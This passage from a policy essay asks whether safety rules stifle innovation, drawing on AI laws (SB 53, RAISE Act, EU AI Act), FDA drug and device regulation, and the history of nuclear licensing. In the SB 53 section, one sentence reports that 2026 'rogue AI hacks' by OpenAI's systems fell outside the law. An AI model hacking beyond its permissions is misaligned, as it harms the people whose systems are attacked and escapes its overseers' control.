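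The law also achieved some of what legislators wanted. The share of new apps that requested at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the law to about 44% after it, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

### French firms with 49 employees

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, used this threshold to measure how regulation affects invention. An earlier version used patent applications from more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank.

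The economists first compared firms of different sizes and found that the share that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. But those firms might have differed from larger ones in other ways, so the economists ran a stronger test based on exports. If demand for valves jumps in Brazil, a French valve-maker that already sells there gains a bigger market for reasons unrelated to its own research. Firms normally respond by inventing more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the extra rules.

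The economists then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They concluded that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules reduced minor improvements but not radical inventions, because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to attempt something big enough to carry it well past 50 employees.

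The drop near the threshold is stronger evidence than the 5.7% figure, which depends on the model. Aghion and colleagues also cite studies with mixed results. In Spain, innovation rose after the government relaxed a labour rule based on firm size. A study of US state laws found that protection against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because inventors were less afraid that an employer would sack them and keep the gains. Another study, of multinational companies, found that employment protection reduced radical inventions but not minor ones, the reverse of the French result. Most of the French duties also concern labour relations, so the effect of product safety rules may differ in size.

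The French case nevertheless shows that tiered rules can discourage a small firm from growing into the next tier. Suppose the duties cost €60,000 a year and each extra worker adds €10,000 to profit. A firm with 49 employees would reduce its profit by hiring one more, and would need 55 employees to return to its original profit. Legislators can reduce the problem by phasing duties in as a firm grows.

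The same effect is probably weaker at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. Few AI developers are near it, and a fast-growing one would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety plan. The computing threshold may have more influence, because a developer could choose to stop training just below 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of new models slightly under that number would be an early sign that developers are doing this.

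### What followed the first AI laws

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, longer than New York's or Illinois's law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes striking advances in AI, in areas from mathematics to coding, during the year after the law passed. Companies covered by the law have kept releasing frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Any prediction that a law like SB 53 would literally halt AI progress was wrong.

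Most of the predictions in California, however, were about the stricter SB 1047. They fail the second step of the check because that bill never took effect. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that even SB 53 became weaker before it passed, after lobbying by technology companies.

Softening a rule can also remove protection. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's systems in 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced SB 1047, considers this a mistake. When legislators soften a rule because of a forecast that was wrong, they may cause a similar loss of protection, which does not appear in any count of products or investment.

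Smaller effects of SB 53 are still unknown. The law does not require companies to publish their compliance costs, so any figure would probably come from the companies, which have a reason to overstate it. A count of withdrawn products could also mislead, since it would include the two models that Anthropic took offline in June because of federal export controls. A company that moves its office out of San Francisco might be doing so because of the law or because of the rent. SB 53's effects will also become harder to isolate, since California has now adopted standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

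It is too early to measure the effects of complying with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies could already be changing their plans in anticipation, as app developers may have done before the GDPR. The American Innovators Network predicted that the 2025 bill would put hundreds of thousands of jobs at risk, but New York has since replaced that bill's text with a milder one, so job losses or growth in 2027 will not properly test the prediction.

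Europe's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Regulators could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, though, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Four months of enforcement is too little time to show a change in investment, and Europe attracted less AI investment than the United States long before the law existed.

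Some companies have withheld AI products from Europe, but the best-known cases came before the AI Act's duties for models applied and involved other laws. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta held back a model that could process images, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection. These decisions hurt European customers and support a complaint about the combined burden of EU rules, but they are not evidence about the AI Act's duties for models.

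The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in certain safety-critical products. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for one group of these systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Parliament approved the change in June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that month.

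Opponents of the Act can fairly cite the delay as evidence of bad planning. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and didn't publish the first standard until October 2026. A company preparing for the original date would have had to guess what regulators would accept, which is expensive and especially hard on small firms.

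The delay is weaker evidence that the duties would have stifled innovation, because they have never applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. If she is right, companies will face the burden in 2027 and 2028. The executives who warned in 2023 of a "critical productivity gap" with the United States might then be proved right, even though the law has so far looked harmless.

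### Why AI's growth does not settle the matter

Growth can hide a loss, as it did in the heater example, so supporters of these laws can't use the advances since SB 53 passed as proof that it did no damage. Kollnig and Binns noted that app downloads rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, which they took as a sign that the GDPR had not seriously hurt the app economy. But the number of new apps fell by half over roughly the same period, a drop that total downloads did not show, whatever its cause.

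Small effects are even harder to see. If the French estimate is right, the rules that apply at 50 employees reduce annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice in the economy as a whole. In AI, where capabilities and spending can change greatly within a year, a law could have an effect several times as large without visibly changing the total.

More detailed comparisons would be a better test. For Europe, researchers could measure the delay between each model's American and European releases, and see whether it has grown since August 2026 only for models with the heaviest duties. For California and New York, they could compare developers just above and just below the thresholds, although there may be too few for a firm answer.

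## Weighing the evidence from medicines and medical devices

The innovation-or-death argument is most likely to be right about medicines. If a regulator delays a good heart drug for two years, some patients die who would have lived, and their families will probably never know why. American drug rules have also changed sharply more than once, so economists can compare what happened before and after.

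### How a drug reaches American patients

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for human trials. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients, and Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. If the drug still looks good, the company applies for approval, and FDA staff usually take six months to a year to review the evidence.

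Congress created much of this system in 1962. A 1938 law already required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale automatically if the agency did not reject it within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA control over human trials and advertising claims, and ended automatic approval.

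Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety evidence under the 1938 law. The new requirement to prove that a drug works was therefore not needed to keep thalidomide out, and it greatly increased the amount of testing. The new control over trials did close a gap, since the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. Someone could reasonably support one of these rules and oppose the other.

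### The fall in new drugs

In an influential 1973 study of the law, the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) quotes him as blaming the law for "all of the observed difference". Expert ratings suggested that the share of ineffective drugs had hardly changed, so he believed patients had lost good drugs as well as bad ones. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic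 magazine profile, gives his estimate of the net cost as $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The argument is weakest where it infers the cause of the gap between Peltzman's prediction and the result, because that gap includes the effect of everything else that changed around 1962. Similarly, the trade association in the earlier heater example would be wrong to blame the fire test for the effects of the mild winter.

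Companies may, for example, have already made the easier discoveries. In that case, research should have started yielding fewer new drugs per dollar before the law passed. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that it did, with the number falling by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960, although the estimate is imprecise. The total number of new drugs still rose slightly, from 39 a year in 1951–54 to 44 a year in 1959–62, because companies spent more on research. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, also pointed out that approvals had fallen in England, France and Germany.

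Thalidomide itself may have made doctors and companies more cautious. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have investigated fewer venturesome drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

Defenders of the law also argued that most of the drugs it kept off the market did not work. An official review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. But that review counted products, including combinations of existing ingredients. According to Peltzman's sources, less than 10% of new ingredients were ineffective, both before and after the law. Sales figures also support him. New drugs from 1957–61 made up 20% of the market at the end of that period, while those from 1967–71 made up 5.5% at the end of theirs. Their market share fell about as steeply as their number, which went from 233 to 76, so the missing drugs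 were probably not just ones that few doctors would have prescribed.

### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues chose Britain as a comparison because its companies and doctors were similar to America's but its rules were looser. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, much as the FDA had done before 1962. Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. British companies drew on the same science as American ones, and thalidomide had harmed British families, so explanations based on the science or on thalidomide should have applied in Britain too.

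The team divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country by what its industry had spent on research about five years earlier.

| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, US | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per million dollars of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in America and about a third in Britain. If the American figure had fallen only as much as Britain's, it would have been about 0.082 in 1966–70, roughly twice what it was, and a new drug would have taken about $12 million of research, in 1963 dollars, instead of about $26 million. More elaborate calculations gave cost increases of between 1.8 and 2.3 times, and the team concluded that the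 law had probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug. Something else that also affected Britain had roughly tripled it. Peltzman was therefore right that the law had a large effect, but probably wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

In 1971 Britain began to require proof that drugs worked, and the changes that followed fit this account. Between the last two periods in the table, output per dollar fell by 58% in Britain but by only 26% in the United States.

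The comparison uses only two years of British figures from before 1962, so one unusual year could have distorted the starting point. British companies also developed drugs with American patients in mind, so the American law would have raised their costs too. That would make the estimate too low, as would the assumption that Britain's own 1963 rules had no effect. The calculation counts new drugs per dollar, so it treats all the extra spending as a loss. Some of that money paid for evidence about which drugs worked, and doctors could use it to choose treatments.

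William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared when selected types of drug became available in the United States and Britain after 1962. He found that some beneficial drugs reached Britain first, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". FDA approval took about seven months on average before the 1962 law and about 27 months from 1967 onward.

The lag was much longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics, which Grabowski and colleagues link to how hard it is to prove that each kind works. An antibiotic often clears an infection within days, while a heart drug may have to prevent attacks over several years. The same standard of evidence therefore delays some fields far more than others. Drug lag also measures only the wait for drugs that turned out to be good, and leaves out any harmful ones that the wait kept from patients.

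### Speeding up the review

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The law did not lower the standard of evidence, so its results come close to showing the effect of delay alone. Over the next decade, review times for standard new drugs roughly halved, from more than two years to just over one.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds that limit by 84,000 years.

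Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need strong safety warnings or to leave the market later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Mary Olson found in the same year that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects. These results do not contradict Philipson's, because a faster system can harm more people and still save lives on balance. But if deadlines rush reviewers, some of the harm comes from the deadlines rather than the additional staff. Legislators who worry about delay can pay for more reviewers without setting deadlines.

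Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines two later cases. After 2017 the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. More companies entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan calculates that this discouraged innovation, because cheap copies reduce what an inventor can earn, but that the savings to patients were worth more than the lost innovation. Looser rules therefore do not always increase innovation. The second case is the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, which had net benefits that Mulligan calls unprecedented. Each week of delay leads to many more deaths during a pandemic than at other times, so this case is weak evidence about how quickly regulators should approve an ordinary drug.

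The FDA now approves many more new drugs than in the late 1960s. Its main drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025 (Eglovitch, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, 2026), and another 46 by 9 October 2026 (FDA, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*, 2026). But the 2025 total includes 12 biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms, and the studies of the 1962 law did not count these. Without them, the 2025 total is 34, compared with about 47 a year in 1957–61, when companies spent far less on research.

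The drug lag may even have reversed. OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025* reports that 70% of the novel drugs the FDA approved that year were approved in the United States before any other country. But this figure covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it can't show how many drugs are available in Europe but not in the United States.

The FDA lost many staff in 2025, and in June it announced vouchers for drugs it considered national priorities, promising decisions within one to two months. In August analysts at the investment bank Jefferies projected 43 approvals for the year across the agency's two main centres, within the usual range, according to BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025). Approvals did not collapse, and the FDA eventually counted 58. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, Bilodeau (2026)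 reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Most drugs that reached the market in the past two years had entered human trials long before, so approval counts cannot yet show whether these changes have affected which projects companies begin.

### Medical devices and the effect of moving down a tier

Medical devices offer the closest test of a tiered rule, because the FDA sorts them by risk and sometimes moves a type of device to another tier. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, typically have to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest group, which includes stents for heart arteries, generally have to provide clinical evidence. A 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason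 to overstate their costs, put the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements at $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these moves as natural experiments. Rogers matched each type of device that the FDA moved between 1980 and 2015 with two types that had similar earlier records but were never moved, and compared how they changed afterwards. Rogers repeated the test with devices for similar ailments and with devices that the FDA moved later. The groups had followed similar paths for the decade before the move, which makes it more likely that the move caused any later difference.

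For devices that dropped from Class III to Class II, patents and new product submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. Other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often as earlier ones, and stock markets valued them about twice as highly. Submissions jumped at once, partly because companies could now sell products they had already developed or were already selling in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as they would if companies had started new research. Patenting on similar devices did not change, so inventors had probably not just switched from one type to another.

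These percentages start from small numbers. A typical device type had about eight patents and one new submission a year before the move. The number of companies new to the FDA rose by 600%, but that was from one every ten years to about seven every ten years. Only 12 device types made this move on the FDA's own initiative, so a few successful ones could strongly influence the average. *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the health economist Matthew Fiedler's response to an earlier draft, restates the effect as about 15 more patents and two more devices a year for each type. It also describes the safety results for these devices as mixed and somewhat noisy.

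Small and inexperienced companies gained the most. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50% among those with the most. This supports the American Innovators Network's complaint that smaller companies are least able to handle paperwork, at least for rules that cost tens of millions of dollars to satisfy.

The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on invention. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of medical procedures using these devices fell by 32%, or by about 13% when human coders instead of a language model matched devices to procedures. Some of these findings have changed between drafts. Rogers reported a price fall of about 35% after moves from Class III to Class II in ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products*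 (2023), but the 2025 draft finds no clear change in prices after those moves.

### What happened to safety

More surprisingly, after devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61–71% compared with the control groups, and patents that mentioned safety became more common. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. In the 1990s, makers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had complied with FDA rules. Class I makers had no such defence, so a dangerous product could cost them more.

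Two further tests support this explanation. Safety improved most among large companies, which have enough money to pay damages. Small companies can go bankrupt instead, and more of the claims against them ended in bankruptcy after the change. In 2015 the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices, but their makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not improve. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to monitor them.

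This is good evidence against the belief that less regulation always means more danger. But the FDA had chosen these devices because they had caused few problems, and the courts could take over some of the FDA's work. A legislature that removed a safety test and protected companies from lawsuits could expect a worse result.

For the riskier devices, which moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in safety. The preferred comparison suggests a substantial rise in hospitalisations, though this could be due to chance. The data cover only 12 device types, so they cannot rule out serious harm.

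The effect on safety also depended on a device's age, with older devices tending to become safer after moving to a lower class and newer ones tending to become more dangerous. Rogers estimates that the effect changed from harmful to helpful at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves to Class I. More than 80% of today's Class III device types are over 30 years old, so Rogers argues that the FDA could relax its rules for many of them. But for moves out of Class III, the gains in patents were largest for younger devices, for which relaxing the rules was also riskiest. Rogers's results therefore support relaxing rules as a technology matures, but provide little evidence about exempting new technology.

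Regulators may be slow to relax safety rules, however. The FDA decided internally to move some soft contact lenses to a lower regulatory class, but took about ten years to announce the change. The change helped produce a patent worth an estimated $930 million and a leading brand of lenses, so patients had probably waited years for better products without any gain in safety.

### The cost of being first

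Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014) used medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first product in each category with the next company's product. The first products spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process. The published version (2017) puts the cost of a delay that long at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

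Stern found that the delay came mostly from uncertainty about what evidence to collect and how to judge it, and had little to do with the novelty of the technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later products fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device. For drugs, by contrast, the earlier studies that Stern cites found that the first company had an advantage. Devices vary more than drugs, which makes it harder to write general rules for testing them.

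Companies that are short of money appear to avoid going first. Their share among pioneers was 25–52% lower than among companies that followed. They may also have lacked the money to develop something new, so the gap can't be attributed to regulation alone. The FDA could have reduced this delay by giving clearer instructions, without accepting weaker evidence. Europe's late technical standards for high-risk AI systems created the same kind of uncertainty.

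### Stents in America and Europe

Stents are small metal tubes that hold open narrowed arteries. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Grennan and Town compared the American and European stent markets from 2004 to 2013, using monthly prices and purchases from nearly 800 hospitals. Both regions checked that stents were safe. The FDA also required proof that they were effective, usually from large randomised trials, while in Europe companies could choose a private certifier that required less evidence.

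European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier, and the more advanced ones, which release a drug, arrived 17 months earlier. But American doctors knew more about the stents they used. Companies had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in America and 20% of those sold in Europe. The typical stent sold in America had been through trials with 1,313 patients, compared with 280 in Europe.

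To test whether the extra information was worth the wait, Grennan and Town studied stents that were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. As results came in, European hospitals' use of those stents rose and became steadier, but neither change occurred for stents that were not in American trials. Uncertainty about quality had been similar for the two groups at first, so the trials probably taught doctors something they could not learn from ordinary use.

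A doctor's experience alone teaches little about which device works better, because one doctor treats too few patients. Suppose one stent leads to a repeat procedure in 5% of patients and another in 10%. A doctor who implants 40 of each would expect two repeats with the first and four with the second, a difference that could easily be luck. In a trial with 650 patients in each group, the expected numbers would be about 33 and 65, a difference that is unlikely to be luck.

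Grennan and Town then built a model that weighed better information against later access, higher costs and fewer products. They calculated that the total benefit would have been greatest if Europe had lengthened its trials by at least 16–17 months. This would have raised the benefit to Europe by about 3–7%, even though each month of trials costs a company about $1.6 million. The FDA's policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one in the model. Europe had also been learning from trials that American rules required, so if America had cut its testing to the European level, the benefit of the European stent market would have fallen by 6.4%.

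So a rule that kept most European stents off the American market may still have been close to right. The loss was also smaller than it might seem, because the 81% of European products that never reached America accounted for only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

The study cannot show what would happen without any safety rule, because both regions tested for safety. It also covers only one product in one decade, and it leaves out the effect of regulation on early research, where Rogers found large gains from lighter rules. Grennan and Town also estimated that benefits could rise by 15–18% if doctors learned as much from monitoring after launch as from trials beforehand, at no extra cost. That is an extreme case, but it suggests that a regulator could safely shorten trials if it could reliably track patients afterwards.

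### Direction, patents and recalls

Rules also affect what kinds of products companies develop. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents shifted towards less invasive ways of delivering treatment and towards new coatings and materials. After moves to Class I, they shifted towards connectors and other modular parts, which probably made devices cheaper. Incentives similarly influence which drugs companies develop. More than half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, for which American law offers tax credits and seven years of protection from competitors.

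Applying this record to AI requires allowing for patents, which give drug companies a period of exclusive sales even after a long wait for approval. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, so a company whose drug is approved ten years after filing has ten years left to sell it without competition. American law can restore up to five years of the lost time, and Europe has a similar scheme for medicines but not for devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes a model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would increase companies' development effort for the European market by about 13%. A developer that gives away its model weights has no period of exclusive sales to extend, so a long delay could remove most of its reasons to publish. AI models also become outdated much faster than drugs, so a 17-month wait, which reduced the value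 of a stent, could leave an AI model with hardly any users.

A regulator can correct some mistakes with drugs by withdrawing them. A recall cannot help patients already harmed, but it prevents new prescriptions. Nobody can recall an AI model's published weights. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring after release, since monitoring is most useful when someone can act on what it finds.

Clinical trials can also miss rare harms, even when they measure common outcomes well. If none of 1,313 patients suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 440. Much of the concern about frontier models involves disasters that may be far less likely than that but could kill many people at once. An AI test modelled on a stent trial could therefore cause a similar delay but provide much less reassurance.

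The transparency laws in California and New York do not require anything like a Phase 3 trial, so the delays after 1962 are better evidence about a proposal to license every powerful model before release than about either law.

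## Weighing the evidence from nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest example for the claim that safety rules stall technology. American utilities were ordering dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s, but they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Between the 1990s and 2020 they began only two nuclear projects and abandoned one after spending $9 billion.

If safety rules caused this, they probably also led to many deaths, because coal pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) estimates that if reactor costs had kept falling as they did until the late 1960s, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. The estimate extrapolates from a short and unusual period. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse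 sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them, so the early prices were lower than the cost of building the reactors. But even a much smaller fall in costs would have let nuclear plants replace some coal.

### How a reactor gets its licence

For decades an American power reactor needed two licences. The company first applied for a construction permit by submitting a preliminary design and an assessment of the site. Staff at the regulator, which since 1975 has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviewed the application. An independent committee of experts gave advice, and opponents could challenge the application at a hearing. When the plant was nearly finished, the company submitted the final design and applied for an operating licence, and opponents could ask for a second hearing. A company could therefore spend billions of dollars before it knew whether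 it would be allowed to run the reactor.

In the meantime the regulator could order changes, called backfits. In 1975 a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the NRC later required plants to separate or shield the cables of backup safety systems so that one fire could not disable them all. Moving a cable on a drawing costs little, but in a half-built plant workers may have to pull the cable out, cut new openings in finished concrete and repeat the inspections. Since the 1980s the NRC has generally had to show that a backfit would make a plant substantially safer and be worth its cost, unless the plant would otherwise be unsafe or break an existing rule.

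Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy 1945–1985*, cites the completion of the Shoreham plant in New York, after 12 years and $4.2 billion, as an example of what then passed for success in the industry. But Shoreham never sold power commercially, partly because of a late change in the rules. In 1980 the NRC began to require detailed plans for protecting everyone within about 10 miles of a plant, and the county and state governments refused to take part in one because they did not believe people could leave Long Island quickly enough. That may have been a good reason not to run a reactor there, but it applied equally in the 1960s, when the utility chose the site.

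In 1989 the NRC added a licensing process that settles most questions before construction. A manufacturer can have a reactor design certified, and a utility can then apply for a single licence to build and operate it.

### As low as reasonably achievable

American rules allow a nuclear plant to expose a member of the public to at most 100 millirem a year, compared with the roughly 620 millirem that the average American receives from all sources. Workers may receive up to 5,000 millirem a year. Under a principle called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), operators must also keep trying to reduce doses that are already below these limits.

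ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The NRC calculates that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35% (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). On a linear model, 10 millirem a year would add a tenth as much risk, or about 1 death for every 2,900 people exposed for life. Because the calculated risk never reaches zero, only the word "reasonably" in "as low as reasonably achievable" limits what a regulator can ask for.

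Experts disagree about how well the word "reasonably" in ALARA has worked. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that operators had driven doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost." McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied to similar complaints that ALARA allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott an example of a bad trade-off. A worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose of radiation may work more slowly and suffer heat stress that does more harm than the radiation would.

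On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA. Operators would not have to reduce public doses that were already below 25 millirem a year, but the maximum doses would stay the same. The NRC argues that ALARA may lead to overcautious measures at low doses, but it estimates that the change would save only $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 90 or so operating reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, while a new plant can cost more than $30 billion. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the change to matter more for companies designing small reactors, which would have clearer requirements to design for. These figures suggest that ALARA, though open-ended and easy to criticize, is a minor part of the cost of nuclear power.

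### Three Mile Island and the cancellations

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building, a thick shell that safety rules required, held in nearly all the radioactive material.

Orders for American nuclear plants had already collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which many people see as the start of the industry's decline. Devanney, a supporter of nuclear power, points out in the blog post *the anti nukes scuppered nuclear* that utilities ordered only a handful of plants after 1975 and none after 1978. Koomey and Nathan Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, counted construction starts, completions and cancellations by year. Utilities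 eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, and about 40% of those cancellations came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, also put the share at about 40%, counting all cancellations between 1960 and 2010.

These dates show that the accident did not start the decline, but they do not rule out regulation as a cause, because the rules had been tightening for years. In 1971 a federal court ordered the regulator to carry out full environmental reviews of new plants, which delayed licences for many months, and the Browns Ferry fire followed in 1975. Construction costs also rose by about 23% a year for reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

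The accident did affect plants still under construction. The NRC required new equipment, more documentation and better emergency plans, and it stationed inspectors at building sites. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time and that the costs of those plants "went through the roof". Koomey's data fit this account. The fastest builders needed about five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972, but much longer for plants begun in 1973 and 1974. Those later plants were probably far enough along by 1979 for changes to be especially disruptive.

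### Falling demand, high interest and unfinished designs

From 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew about 7% a year, so utilities expected to need twice as many power stations within a decade. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally want 15–20% more capacity than customers use at the busiest moment of the year. They had 27% more in 1974 and 35% more in 1975, and the figure stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. A company with that much spare capacity has little reason to order a reactor, whatever the safety rules are. It also has a reason to build slowly, so utilities probably chose some of the long construction times that critics blame on the NRC.

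Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. A utility borrows to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it runs, so high rates make delay much more expensive. Suppose a plant costs $2 billion before interest, and the builder spends this evenly over the construction period.

| Construction time | Total cost at 6% interest | Total cost at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $2.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
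| 12 years | $2.9 billion | $4.3 billion |

Doubling the interest rate adds about $0.4 billion to the cost of the plant built in five years. Seven more years of construction add about $0.6 billion if the rate stays at 6%. Together they add $1.9 billion, and about half of that increase occurs only when both happen. If a regulator caused the delay and the central bank caused the high rates, there is no correct way to divide that half between them, so any exact percentage for regulation's share of the total depends on an arbitrary choice.

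Utilities also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the NRC. They rushed to build larger reactors before they had much experience with smaller ones, and some began construction with as little as 10% of the design finished. Each utility hired its own engineers, who designed a different plant around the reactor. At Diablo Canyon in California, which took 17 years and $5.6 billion to build, the owner discovered in 1981 that builders had reversed the positions of pipe supports meant to protect the plant in an earthquake. Few people would want the regulator to have ignored that mistake, even though a critic could count the repair time as regulatory delay.

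Coal-fired plants offer a rough comparison group because the same utilities built them with similar labour and at the same interest rates. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst whose 1981 book Koomey cites, calculated that between 1971 and 1978 the cost of a new nuclear plant rose by 142% after inflation and the cost of a new coal plant by 68%. If nuclear costs had risen only as fast as coal's, a plant that cost $100 in 1971 would have cost $168 in 1978 instead of $242. The remaining $74, about half of the increase, came from something specific to nuclear power. Changing safety rules are the most obvious explanation, but unfinished designs and larger, more complicated reactors also contributed. Coal plants also faced new pollution rules, so regulation accounts for some of the $68 increase common to both.

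### Where the money went

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of American costs. Across the 107 American plants it covers, the construction cost of a new plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. With most technologies, costs fall as companies gain experience, and forecasts for nuclear power often assume savings of 1–10% per doubling.

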